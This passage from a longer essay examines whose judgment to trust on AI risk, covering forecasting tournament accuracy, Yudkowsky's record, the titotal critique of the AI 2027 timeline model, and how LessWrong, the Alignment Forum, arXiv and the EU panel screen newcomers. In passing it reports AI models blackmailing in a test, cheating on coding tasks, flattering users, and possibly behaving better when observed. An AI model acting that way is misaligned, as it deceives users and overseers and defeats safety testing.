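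Reciprocal scoring rewards people for guessing the common opinion, so it penalises anybody who has noticed something the others missed, unless that person knows the others have missed it. In both groups, the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the danger. But the superforecasters were better at this than the other group only because they predicted one another well, and they are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot.

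Very small probabilities are hard to elicit. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of the probability of extinction fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less affected by the wording, but nobody had tested this.

### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to what happened in AI. The first three questions were about language models' scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY).

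| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The ratio of the groups' average probabilities, 24.6 to 9.7 per cent, favours the experts by only 2.5 to 1. This is a more sensible measure than the product of the ratios for the four questions, which favours the experts by about 65 to 1. Multiplying the ratios treats the questions as independent, but all four depended on how fast language models improved.

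Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

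Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Choosing the right kind of forecaster helped much less, since the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

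The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The organisers therefore could not use accuracy, as they had hoped, to tell whose views on extinction deserved more trust.

Waiting longer will help only a little. Superforecasters gave a 99.62 per cent probability that AI will not have destroyed humanity by 2100, and experts gave 97 per cent. If they are right, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1. If AI does destroy humanity, almost no one will be left to score the forecasts. The questions for 2030 are more informative. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent probability that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9 per cent.

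### Who expected AI to advance so fast

The tournament had few questions about AI, but others have made larger comparisons since. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

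Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a survey from December 2024 of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He also forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

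Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. The same respondents underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, by 20 percentage points, and overestimated the best score on a test of fixing software bugs, predicting 88 per cent when it was 81. Forecasts a few months ahead seem to have been reasonable. The large misses were in longer-range forecasts, as progress continued on a faster trend that Todd and others had expected to fade.

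*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes forecasts of AI benchmarks that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. At first, superforecasters and AI experts both greatly underestimated progress. By the second year the AI experts had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

All this is decent evidence that knowledge of AI helps with forecasting AI, and that a good record in geopolitics carries over less well than one might hope. But Todd's comparison has the same flaw as the invented example. On nearly all of the questions, people who expected fast progress scored better, so anyone who habitually expects it would have looked like an expert. Company leaders can also see unreleased systems and direct money towards making their own forecasts come true. Sounding optimistic helps them attract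 investors, so they would have sounded much the same if progress had stalled. Above all, expecting powerful AI soon is compatible with any view about whether it will be dangerous.

### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky is probably the most influential participant in the debate without a degree, and many newcomers take their level of alarm from him. He came to the subject through nanotechnology. In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that machines able to build things atom by atom would arrive by 2010. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse them and might destroy the planet, and that the best hope was to build a superintelligence first. The institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in large part for this reason, and it set out to build a superintelligence itself. He concluded only later that making one safe was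 the harder problem.

Academics have taken some of Yudkowsky's work seriously. A philosophy journal rejected a paper on decision theory that he wrote with his colleague Nate Soares, but one of its referees was willing to consider a revised version. Soares also defended the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, with a philosophy professor as his co-author. This is some evidence of Yudkowsky's skill with abstract arguments, but not of the accuracy of his forecasts.

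Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined the forecasts in 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel advises people to read Yudkowsky's arguments but to defer to his estimates no more than to those of any other clever person who has thought about AI for a long time. He gives six examples:

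| Example | How clear the mistake is |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and, by default, cause human extinction | The date has passed |
| His own small team would build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The central dates have passed, though the full range ran to 2020 |
| A few programmers with little computing power could build an AI that took off abruptly | Progress has needed enormous computing power and data |
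| The arguments of the early 2010s justified a roughly 50 per cent chance of doom | Depends on how serious one thinks the gaps in them were |
| Theorems about consistent preferences show that advanced AI will be dangerous | Depends on whether one accepts later criticism |
| He has not publicly taken these misses into account | Garfinkel had not read everything Yudkowsky wrote |

The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who put more emphasis on computing power and data. When Hanson pressed him on how large a jump he had in mind, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output might plausibly grow by 20 orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson did not foresee modern machine learning either, but his position fits it better.

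Only the nanotechnology and small-team examples are failed predictions that had dates attached. Yudkowsky made both when he was very young, and he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replies that the early error resembles the current forecast, because in both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than other people that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky, when writing about his early mistakes, mostly explains why he was slow to worry about AI, not why he was so confident. The similarity is a fair reason for some suspicion, though errors someone made at twenty are weaker evidence about their judgment than errors made at forty.

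Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. The post does not give the total number of forecasts, and six bad ones would be a terrible record out of ten but might be a superb one out of 200. After discussion with readers, Garfinkel accepted that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He also did not search anyone else's writing for mistakes in the same way, so the list cannot show that Yudkowsky's record is worse than that of other people who have written about AI for decades.

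Garfinkel's advice holds despite these objections, because it does not require Yudkowsky to be worse than others. Giving one person's estimate extra weight requires evidence that this person forecasts better than others, and a mixed record does not supply it. The best evidence in Yudkowsky's favour is that he worried about advanced AI long before most researchers did. Garfinkel credits him and Bostrom with doing more than anyone else to develop these concerns. Because many experts now take the subject seriously, his early concern is a reason to hear him out, but it does not support a probability close to 100 per cent over the much lower figures that most of those experts give.

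### Predictions that nobody can score

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods like today's will produce AI systems whose preferences are complicated, unpredictable and almost certainly at odds with human ones. They say that such systems, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about the systems that will exist before a superintelligence does. They accept that nobody can demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. But they say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make models this capable friendly, and have treated each new finding as compatible with what they already believed. If so, the theory has no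 record of predictions to score. The three critics have an interest in Yudkowsky and Soares's book being wrong, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they say at the start that people accuse their work of endangering the world.

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of models misbehaving, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human behaviour and fits a theory of "human drives" better. This reply also undercuts their own charge, because if the evidence can favour one theory over the other, then the theory of alien drives does predict something about present systems, even if only vaguely.

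Readers of the essay on an effective altruism forum defended the book on other grounds. One argued that some dangers will appear only once systems are very capable, so a lack of examples now is no objection. The same reader said that when researchers do produce an example, sceptics dismiss it as artificial. Another thought it hardly mattered whether an AI's motives were alien, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

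The first defence is logically sound, but it leaves the theory's supporters with only their argument. If, according to the theory, weak systems will look safe whether or not strong ones are deadly, then safe-looking systems are no evidence against it, but nothing observed before the catastrophe can earn its supporters credit either. Yudkowsky and Soares could earn some credit by predicting which kinds of misbehaviour should become more common as models improve, and how common, so that others could score them.

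### What a persistent pseudonym offers and hides

The forum post's unknown author could build a record too by keeping the same pseudonym. Readers could then look up what the author predicted two years ago, and whether the author corrected mistakes or quietly stopped mentioning them. An author who has spent years earning a good reputation under a pseudonym also risks damaging it by being careless. Forum votes accumulate under the pseudonym as well, but they show what readers liked, which may not have turned out to be true.

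A pseudonym also protects critics. An employee of an AI company may think its safety tests are useless, and a doctoral student may have found an error in the work of a professor whose reference they need. Both may keep quiet if they have to sign their names. Longino wanted criticism to expose the assumptions a community shares, and the people best placed to notice a bad assumption often depend on others who hold it.

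Readers cannot see who employs or funds a pseudonymous writer, so they lose most of the evidence about interests that Goldman describes. They also cannot check a writer's claim to be a doctor or an engineer. If one person runs three accounts that agree, the accounts look like three independent opinions, although the second and third add no evidence in Goldman's formula.

Pseudonymous writers can also abandon a bad record more easily. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, so someone with eight accounts can publish a different set on each, then delete the seven that turn out to contain a mistake. The remaining account has a perfect record that took no skill to produce. People who use their real names can delete old predictions too, but they can't as easily start over under another name. Longer records make the trick harder, since covering every set of answers to ten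 questions would take 1,024 accounts, and 20 questions would take more than a million.

How much a writer's identity matters depends on what the writer contributes. Readers who can check a calculation themselves gain little from knowing who did it, and a good argument can likewise make its author's authority matter less. But if a writer claims to have seen an AI company's secret results, the claim's credibility depends on who the writer is.

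### titotal and the AI 2027 model

A critic who writes as titotal has provided a good test. In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one ending, kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Unlike other such stories, it came with technical appendices, including a computer model of when AI would be able to do all the coding work of the best engineers, much faster and more cheaply.

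Two months later, titotal (2025) criticized that model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. titotal claims to be a computational physicist and no expert on AI. Readers cannot confirm the profession, but they need only school mathematics to check the most striking finding.

One version of the model extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The trend concerns the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person if AI can complete tasks of that length 80 per cent of the time. The model started at 15 minutes. In the version that titotal criticised most, the horizon first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

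4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity in 45 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon would have doubled only ten times by then, to 256 hours. The starting point doesn't affect the date, so even AI that could manage only tasks lasting a nanosecond would get there in 45 months. When a Reddit user started the full simulation at 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in the middle of 2026.

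titotal admits that a curve like this might be acceptable as an approximation over a short period. But a lot depended on the 10 per cent figure, and the modellers had not explained why they chose it. They varied other parameters to allow for uncertainty but kept this one fixed.

Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, checked a draft of *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* for factual errors. He and his colleagues later published a long reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, in which they rejected most of the criticisms but accepted several.

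| Criticism | What the modellers did |
|---|---|
| The 10 per cent figure had no uncertainty | Lifland changed this in an updated version |
| An argument from shorter delays before release pointed the wrong way | Lifland agreed to remove it |
| The model fitted past data badly | They blamed a bug for most of this and fixed it |
| They gave the accelerating curve too much weight | They disagreed, and would now give it more than the original 45 per cent |
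| Nobody should base life decisions on such a model | They disagreed, saying that a model with intuition is better than intuition alone |

The modellers justify the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon. If such a system ever exists, the curve has to reach infinity at some finite point, which a steady exponential never does. This is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it does not show that acceleration had already begun in 2025 or that 10 per cent was the right rate.

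Fixing the bug alone made the median date about nine months later. That fix, corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller changes together moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent. The modellers had offered a bounty for finding mistakes and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

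Another blogger who had gone through the code writes in *The practical value of flawed models* that they had distrusted the accelerating curve but missed how strange it was, along with several other problems that titotal found. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for the substance of the critique, but disliked the word "bad" in its title and thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data.

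The forecasts have done fairly well so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and they raised this to about 75 per cent in July 2026. They were grading their own forecast, and they acknowledged an error in a graph they had originally shared. But Todd also ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he examined. It overestimated the pace of progress, while most other forecasts underestimated it.

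This doesn't make titotal's criticisms wrong, since a faulty model can give a roughly correct answer, and the model was meant to date a particular milestone rather than measure the general pace of progress. But it does limit what readers can infer about titotal. Someone who finds real errors in a complicated model, and persuades its makers to correct them, deserves a reply the next time they criticise one. We don't know whether titotal would predict AI progress better than the people they criticised. titotal wrote a rival scenario, *Slopworld*, for a contest the modellers ran, but said that it was not a forecast, so there is nothing to score.

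## Screening first submissions from unknown authors

A pseudonymous writer can't build a record until somebody publishes their work. On LessWrong, a moderator has to approve a new user's first post. On arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review, a newcomer needs the support of an established author. Both sites have tightened their rules because language models let people produce plausible writing much faster than anyone can check it.

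### How LessWrong reviews a first post

When a new user submits a first post or comment to LessWrong, a staff member reads it before it goes live. Moderators used to either publish weak submissions and let users vote them down, which wasted many people's time, or block them out of sight, so nobody could catch the moderators' mistakes. In 2023 they announced a compromise in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. They still block weak submissions, but they usually tell the author why, and they put the text in a public log of rejections.

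An author who disagrees can write to the moderators, raise the matter in a monthly open thread, or write a new post about moderation on the site. Someone with nothing published would presumably have to get that post through the same review. The moderators say they are willing to listen but don't promise to change their decisions.

Moderators tell newcomers that a first post is a bit like a university application, and that they hold writing about AI to a particularly high standard. Around the time the log opened, they were rejecting about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from fairly new users met the bar. One moderator worried that such warnings would mostly delay scrupulous people, who may also be the most likely to write something good. According to the announcement of the log, however, newcomers should be less afraid to post, because the worst they can now expect is some feedback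 from the moderators instead of a pile of downvotes. The log cannot show which view is right, because it contains nothing by people who never submitted.

### Tests of quality and tests of familiarity

The moderators have published their standard reasons for rejection. Some concern the quality of the post, and others concern whether its author knows the community.

| Reason for rejection | What it mainly tests | Who might fail despite having a sound argument |
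|---|---|---|
| Muddled reasoning, such as conclusions that do not follow | Quality | Someone who is right but explains it badly |
| An introduction that hides the main point | Presentation | Someone used to academic papers |
| Introductory AI content | Both | Someone who worked out a well-known argument alone |
| Ignoring prior discussion | Familiarity | A researcher who has read the journals but not the forum |
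| Missing "rationality basics", such as making predictions and putting numbers on uncertainty | Both | A lawyer or historian who argues carefully without numbers |
| A post written for another audience | Familiarity | A scientist with a good but rhetorical blog |
| Gratuitous offence | Conduct | Someone rude |

LessWrong moderators would probably judge an unknown author's first post too introductory if it argued that AI systems could learn to look good in safety tests. Users there have discussed that argument for years, so a moderator might reject the post even though most regular users would agree with it. This is a reasonable way to save readers' time. The author could respond by replicating an experiment, which would supply new evidence, and the moderators say they look for new evidence as well as new points.

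Rejecting people for ignoring prior discussion is harder to defend. No community can keep answering the same objection forever, and on Longino's account it doesn't have to. But the moderators define prior discussion as what much of the LessWrong audience already knows, and they recommend linking to LessWrong posts to show familiarity with it. Somebody who has trained neural networks for ten years may have five objections to the case for catastrophe, including one that forum members have never considered and four that they have already answered. To get the new objection published, this critic must first study the forum's writings, which a long-standing reader who agrees with the forum has already done. The extra work falls on the outsiders who are best placed to notice an assumption that all the regulars share.

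Moderators could reduce the problem by naming the earlier post that answers the objection, so that the author could read it and judge whether it does. If they can't name one, they have no good reason to reject the new post for raising an objection that has already been answered. Moderators do often add a specific message to the standard ones.

Screening also depends on what moderators can check quickly. Two moderators disagreed over short stories by new users. One thought it was impossible to judge a story from a few paragraphs, had no time to read the rest, and wanted newcomers to post something easier to evaluate first. A long and unusual argument about AI is also hard to judge from a few paragraphs.

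### The Alignment Forum dispute of 2021

LessWrong's team also runs the Alignment Forum, a more selective site for AI safety research. Everything on the Alignment Forum appears on LessWrong too, but only some LessWrong posts and comments reach the Alignment Forum. In 2021, a doctoral student working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside machine learning models, complained about how the forum admitted members in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*.

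The student applied for membership of the Alignment Forum twice in 2020, describing the research and the doctorate in the second application, and heard nothing. Meanwhile, the student was writing a long review of interpretability papers with Owen Shen, who was already a member. In December, Shen contacted a moderator, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the moderators could promote it. The pair declined because Shen could post it on the Alignment Forum directly. A third application also went unanswered. The student learned only in April, when Shen asked again, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators promoted them.

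Shen published the review, and the student could not reply to comments on it. When Shen asked whether the review had changed anything, a moderator said no. The moderator explained that nobody was responsible for promotions and offered to ask the team, but soon afterwards reported being too busy for the next few weeks.

The student complained mainly that applicants needed a friend inside the forum to get any answer. The student also thought that a closed forum would lose good contributors, and that AI researchers elsewhere, many of whom already considered AI safety a fringe subject, would take it less seriously if they learned the forum was closed. The student also found it odd to make people go through LessWrong, because an academic may want to discuss AI safety without joining a rationality community.

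A moderator apologised for the student's experience and explained how the system was meant to work. The team used the form to help plan its next round of invitations and did not normally reply to it. Because members could promote any post or comment to the Alignment Forum, the team invited almost nobody without a long record of good work on alignment. Members were therefore more like curators than authors, and most people with posts there were not members. The student could not answer comments as a co-author because of a bug, which the moderator promised to fix. Anyone could also comment on the LessWrong copy of a post, and good comments were usually moved to the Alignment Forum within a day.

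The moderator also defended keeping the forum closed. Almost all the researchers the team consulted said they would not take part in an open forum because discussion on such sites is so poor. Trial memberships would need more moderating than the team could manage, and earlier alignment forums had failed because too few people kept visiting them.

The student found much of this helpful but said that the application form had mentioned neither the long record nor the curator's role. The student asked how long a record people needed and whether their own would be enough. They had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get a post onto the Alignment Forum. Conferences are selective, but anyone may submit a paper and receive a decision, whereas an outsider to the Alignment Forum could only post on LessWrong and hope that a member noticed. The student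 wanted a way to request promotion to the Forum and hear the reasons for a refusal, but admitted that this might turn into peer review.

The moderators had good reason to be careful about whom they allowed to promote other people's work, since a poor choice would affect every reader. That is a reason to restrict influence, but the student mostly wanted a hearing and the chance to reply. LessWrong offered both, though the student did not want the review to appear only there.

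The moderators have a much weaker defence against the charge of secrecy. Longino's third norm is that there should be public standards to which critics can appeal, and applicants cannot appeal to a standard they learn about only six months after applying. The team also had evidence about this applicant, who was partway through a relevant doctorate and had written safety research that specialists had accepted. The moderator blamed the delays partly on Shen contacting someone who had little to do with the Alignment Forum. But Shen had received some replies to those messages and none to the three applications through the website.

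### What a flood of submissions does to a screen

Reviewers who keep the same standard can still publish much worse work if a smaller share of submissions is good. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 first posts, of which 20 are good. Its moderators pass 80 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. They publish 16 good posts and 49 bad ones, so about 25 per cent of what they publish is good.

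Now suppose that language models add 4,000 bad posts and no good ones, and that the moderators still pass the same percentages of good and bad posts. They publish the same 16 good posts but 249 bad ones, so only 6 per cent of what they publish is good. A reader who used to give a newcomer some credit for passing review should now give much less.

The moderators would have to pass only 1 per cent of bad posts to restore the old ratio without losing more good ones. They would need to judge much more accurately, with less time for each post. At five minutes a post, reading 1,000 takes 83 hours and reading 5,000 takes 417.

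Raising the standard is easier, but it means rejecting more good posts. If moderators score every post and publish those above a cut-off, and the scores of good and bad posts follow two bell curves of equal width, the original pass rates imply that the average good post scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average bad one. If the moderators then raise the cut-off until good posts again make up a quarter of what they publish, they pass 0.6 per cent of the bad posts and only about half of the good ones.

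| | 1,000 submissions | 5,000, same cut-off | 5,000, higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good posts published | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Bad posts published | 49 of 980 | 249 of 4,980 | 30 of 4,980 |
| Good share of what appears | 25% | 6% | 25% |

Ten good authors now fail instead of four, although their work is no worse than before.

A public log of rejections would do little to reveal such losses. Even in the original case, only four of the 935 rejected posts are good. Someone who read 60 of them at random would have about a three in four chance of finding no good ones, and might conclude that the moderators were not rejecting any good authors, when they had turned away a fifth of them. To find out how many good posts a screen rejects, somebody would have to read most of the log, or submit posts already known to be good and count how many are rejected.

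### Advice for people who think they have made a breakthrough

A clear, well-organised essay used to show that its author had put in some effort. One LessWrong user describes writing something yourself as a "proof-of-work" that language models greatly weaken or destroy. Chatbots also tend to praise their users' ideas, and some people come away believing they have made a scientific discovery.

In September 2025, a LessWrong user advised unknown authors to ask a leading model that had no part in developing their idea for a critical assessment, and to decide beforehand how they would respond to the answer. The next steps were to state a precise hypothesis, register its predictions publicly and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.

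Other users objected that plenty of science doesn't fit this pattern. Researchers also build instruments, collect observations and find simpler explanations of known results, and Darwin's theory began by explaining what people had already seen. The advice's author agreed with much of this but feared that people fooled by a chatbot would seize on any exception. Many of the rejected posts contained elementary nonsense, such as adding quantities in different units.

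If moderators required an experiment for every claim about AI risk, they would have to turn away both sceptics and believers. Experiments can test whether present models behave better when they appear to be under observation, but not whether a much more capable system would overpower humanity.

Asking another chatbot was also unreliable in 2025. One user tried the recommended prompt on their own speculative essay about ageing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called it valid "to a very large extent" and praised it lavishly, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave it two out of ten for novelty. Newer models may do better, but newcomers learn very little if they ask several and believe the most favourable answer.

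Warnings can also hurt people whose ideas might deserve attention. Another reader was well into such a project when they read the advice, and felt humiliated. They kept working and wrote to experts, but got no answers. Eventually they decided to prepare the work for peer review because reviewers would at least have to look at it.

### Whether the words are the author's own

LessWrong bars first-time writers from using any AI-written text, according to a note on the page for its 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. The policy allows established users to write with the help of a language model if they add significant value and vouch for the result. They should also spend at least a minute on every 50 words and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

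The moderators later admitted that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* describes the policy that replaced it in 2026. Authors must now put text that a language model wrote or substantially revised into a marked block that names the model. Light editing needs no label, nor do facts and arguments that a person found with a model's help and put into their own words. Software checks all posts and rejects those with too much unmarked machine writing, whoever posted them. New users still face a near-complete ban, although they may write in their own language and have a model translate it word for word.

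The moderators' reason is that readers want to know what a person thinks. Someone who writes that a result surprised them, or that they are confident of a claim, is reporting their own state of mind. If a model wrote the sentence, the author may find when questioned that they aren't confident at all. One moderator cares more about whether the author can vouch that the text is worth other people's time. Posting it implies that it is, and someone who has only skimmed a model's output cannot honestly imply that.

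How much it matters that a machine phrased a submission depends on the reader. Someone who can check every step of the argument loses little. But most readers of an argument about AI risk have to take some of it on trust, and they will also want to question the author. A critic who can't explain their own objection can't take part in the exchange of criticism and reply that Longino thought knowledge depends on.

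The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected that the rule treats very different practices alike. Nanda often dictates a full rough draft, has a model clean it up in the style of earlier posts, and then edits the result. Read literally, the rule would have required the label on several of Nanda's widely read posts, and many readers would take the label as a sign that a post was not worth reading. Moderators replied that the posts were fine and that the detector would not have flagged them. Nanda asked why authors could not simply declare that they stood by every word. A moderator answered that people, including some with high karma (the score users gain from other people's votes), are surprisingly bad at judging whether they do.

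Another user's experience supports the moderator. This user dictated drafts of two-thirds of a long series to a model and at first saw no difference from their normal writing. When they reread the drafts, they found them nearly useless to anyone else and rewrote almost every sentence by hand. They mainly blamed the dictation, which had left out too much of the explanation.

Some users worried more about ideas than about wording. The rule lets an author rewrite a chatbot's bad argument by hand without labelling it, but requires a label on an original argument if a chatbot rewrote the prose. This is a weakness in the rule as a test of quality, but moderators can look for machine-written prose, whereas they have no way to detect where an idea came from. Their exceptions also favour people they know, since newcomers can't point to years of earlier work when asking for leeway.

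The Effective Altruism Forum, where people also debate AI risk, tells readers about AI-written text instead of blocking posts. It first asked authors to disclose machine-written text. Some who had barely used a model disclosed it needlessly, while others posted almost unedited output and claimed to have revised it heavily. Since July 2026, the forum has scored each post with a detection program called Pangram and used the score to label the post as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or to leave it unlabelled. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little machine writing would get no label. Authors can see the label while drafting and can dispute it.

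Wrongly labeling a post does less harm than wrongly rejecting it, because readers can still see the post and decide for themselves. But readers then have to do the sorting, and in the invented example they would face thousands of bad posts.

### Endorsement and rationing at arXiv

Most researchers with an address at a university or other recognised institution could previously post to arXiv without an endorsement. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed one from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, says the change is a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

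Endorsers must have posted several papers in the field within the past few years. They are supposed to know the author or look at the work, and to refuse people who don't know the basic facts of the field or whose work has no connection with current research. They do not review the paper or check that it is correct. Endorsement again tests familiarity more than quality, though it requires less familiarity than LessWrong does.

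The new rule removes a formal advantage of people with university email addresses, but it doesn't make the step equally easy. A doctoral student can usually ask a supervisor. An independent researcher may have to write to strangers, and arXiv discourages people from emailing many of them at once. The *Open Letter* (2026), published by one such researcher, argues that the system puts outsiders at a structural disadvantage and proposes that arXiv hold their papers provisionally while its own staff review them. By the researcher's account, arXiv did not address the argument and said it could make no exceptions, even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. The proposal would help people without contacts, but it would add to the work arXiv is trying to reduce.

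Authors who post unchecked output from a language model also risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reports. arXiv's scientific director says a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. Anyone can repeat this test, unlike a judgment about style, and honest newcomers can be sure of passing it if they check their papers.

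On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Nobody may have more than three active at once. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the monthly limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they led to almost 9,000 support requests. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate share of volunteers' time. Good papers were waiting days or weeks as a result.

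If Dietterich is right, a cap is a sensible remedy. Suppose the 4,000 extra bad posts in the invented example all arrive in one month from 200 people who send 20 each. A limit of two posts per person would cut them to 400. With the original pass rates, 16 of the 85 published posts would be good, or 19 per cent, and no good author would have to meet a higher standard. If 4,000 people sent one post each, the cap would leave the share of good posts at 6 per cent.

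The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting, which people who work alone cannot do. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is limiting the flow of science to what its volunteers have time for, when AI tools now let people go from a question to a result in days. She also notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit. But few newcomers will have three papers ready in a month, and for most of them the endorsement is the bigger obstacle.

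Some restrictions on submissions directly affect arguments about AI risk. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting position papers and review articles in computer science unless they had already been through peer review. An argument that safety tests might pass a dangerous system would usually count as a position paper unless it came with new experiments. SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, went further. From November 2025, it turned away most papers on AI for about three months, including theories about AI's future, as its director Cohen (2026) explains. It wanted to relieve its moderators and give them time to write a policy. During those months, an author with a new theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe could not have posted it there, regardless of the theory's quality or the author's degrees.

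## Choosing members of expert panels and survey samples

An expert panel has a fixed number of seats, whereas a forum can publish every good post it receives. Panel members also have more influence than people who post, because they vote and governments may act on the result. Survey researchers make a similar choice when they decide whom to invite, since newspapers tend to report the answers as what experts believe.

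### The European Union's panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the officials who enforce it. If a simple majority of its members agree, the panel can formally alert those officials that an AI model poses a risk to the Union as a whole. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that the European Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026. In October they held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

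The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for "A PhD in a relevant area OR equivalent experience". The call does not define equivalent experience, so ten years of testing models might be enough, or the Commission might also have wanted published research. Applicants also had to show professional experience and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. The call states no alternative to that condition, so it may be a bigger obstacle for self-taught people than the doctorate.

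Applicants needed expertise in at least one of eight areas. One of these covers misaligned goals, deceptive behaviour and loss of control, so the subject of the forum post would have been eligible.

The European Commission's public list gives members' names and nationalities, along with the fact that most work in academia, but not their degrees. Their biographies are in a separate document. A self-taught person deciding whether to apply next time cannot tell from the list whether anyone was selected on the basis of equivalent experience. The Commission could clarify this by publishing the number of members selected that way.

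### Nationality quotas and independence

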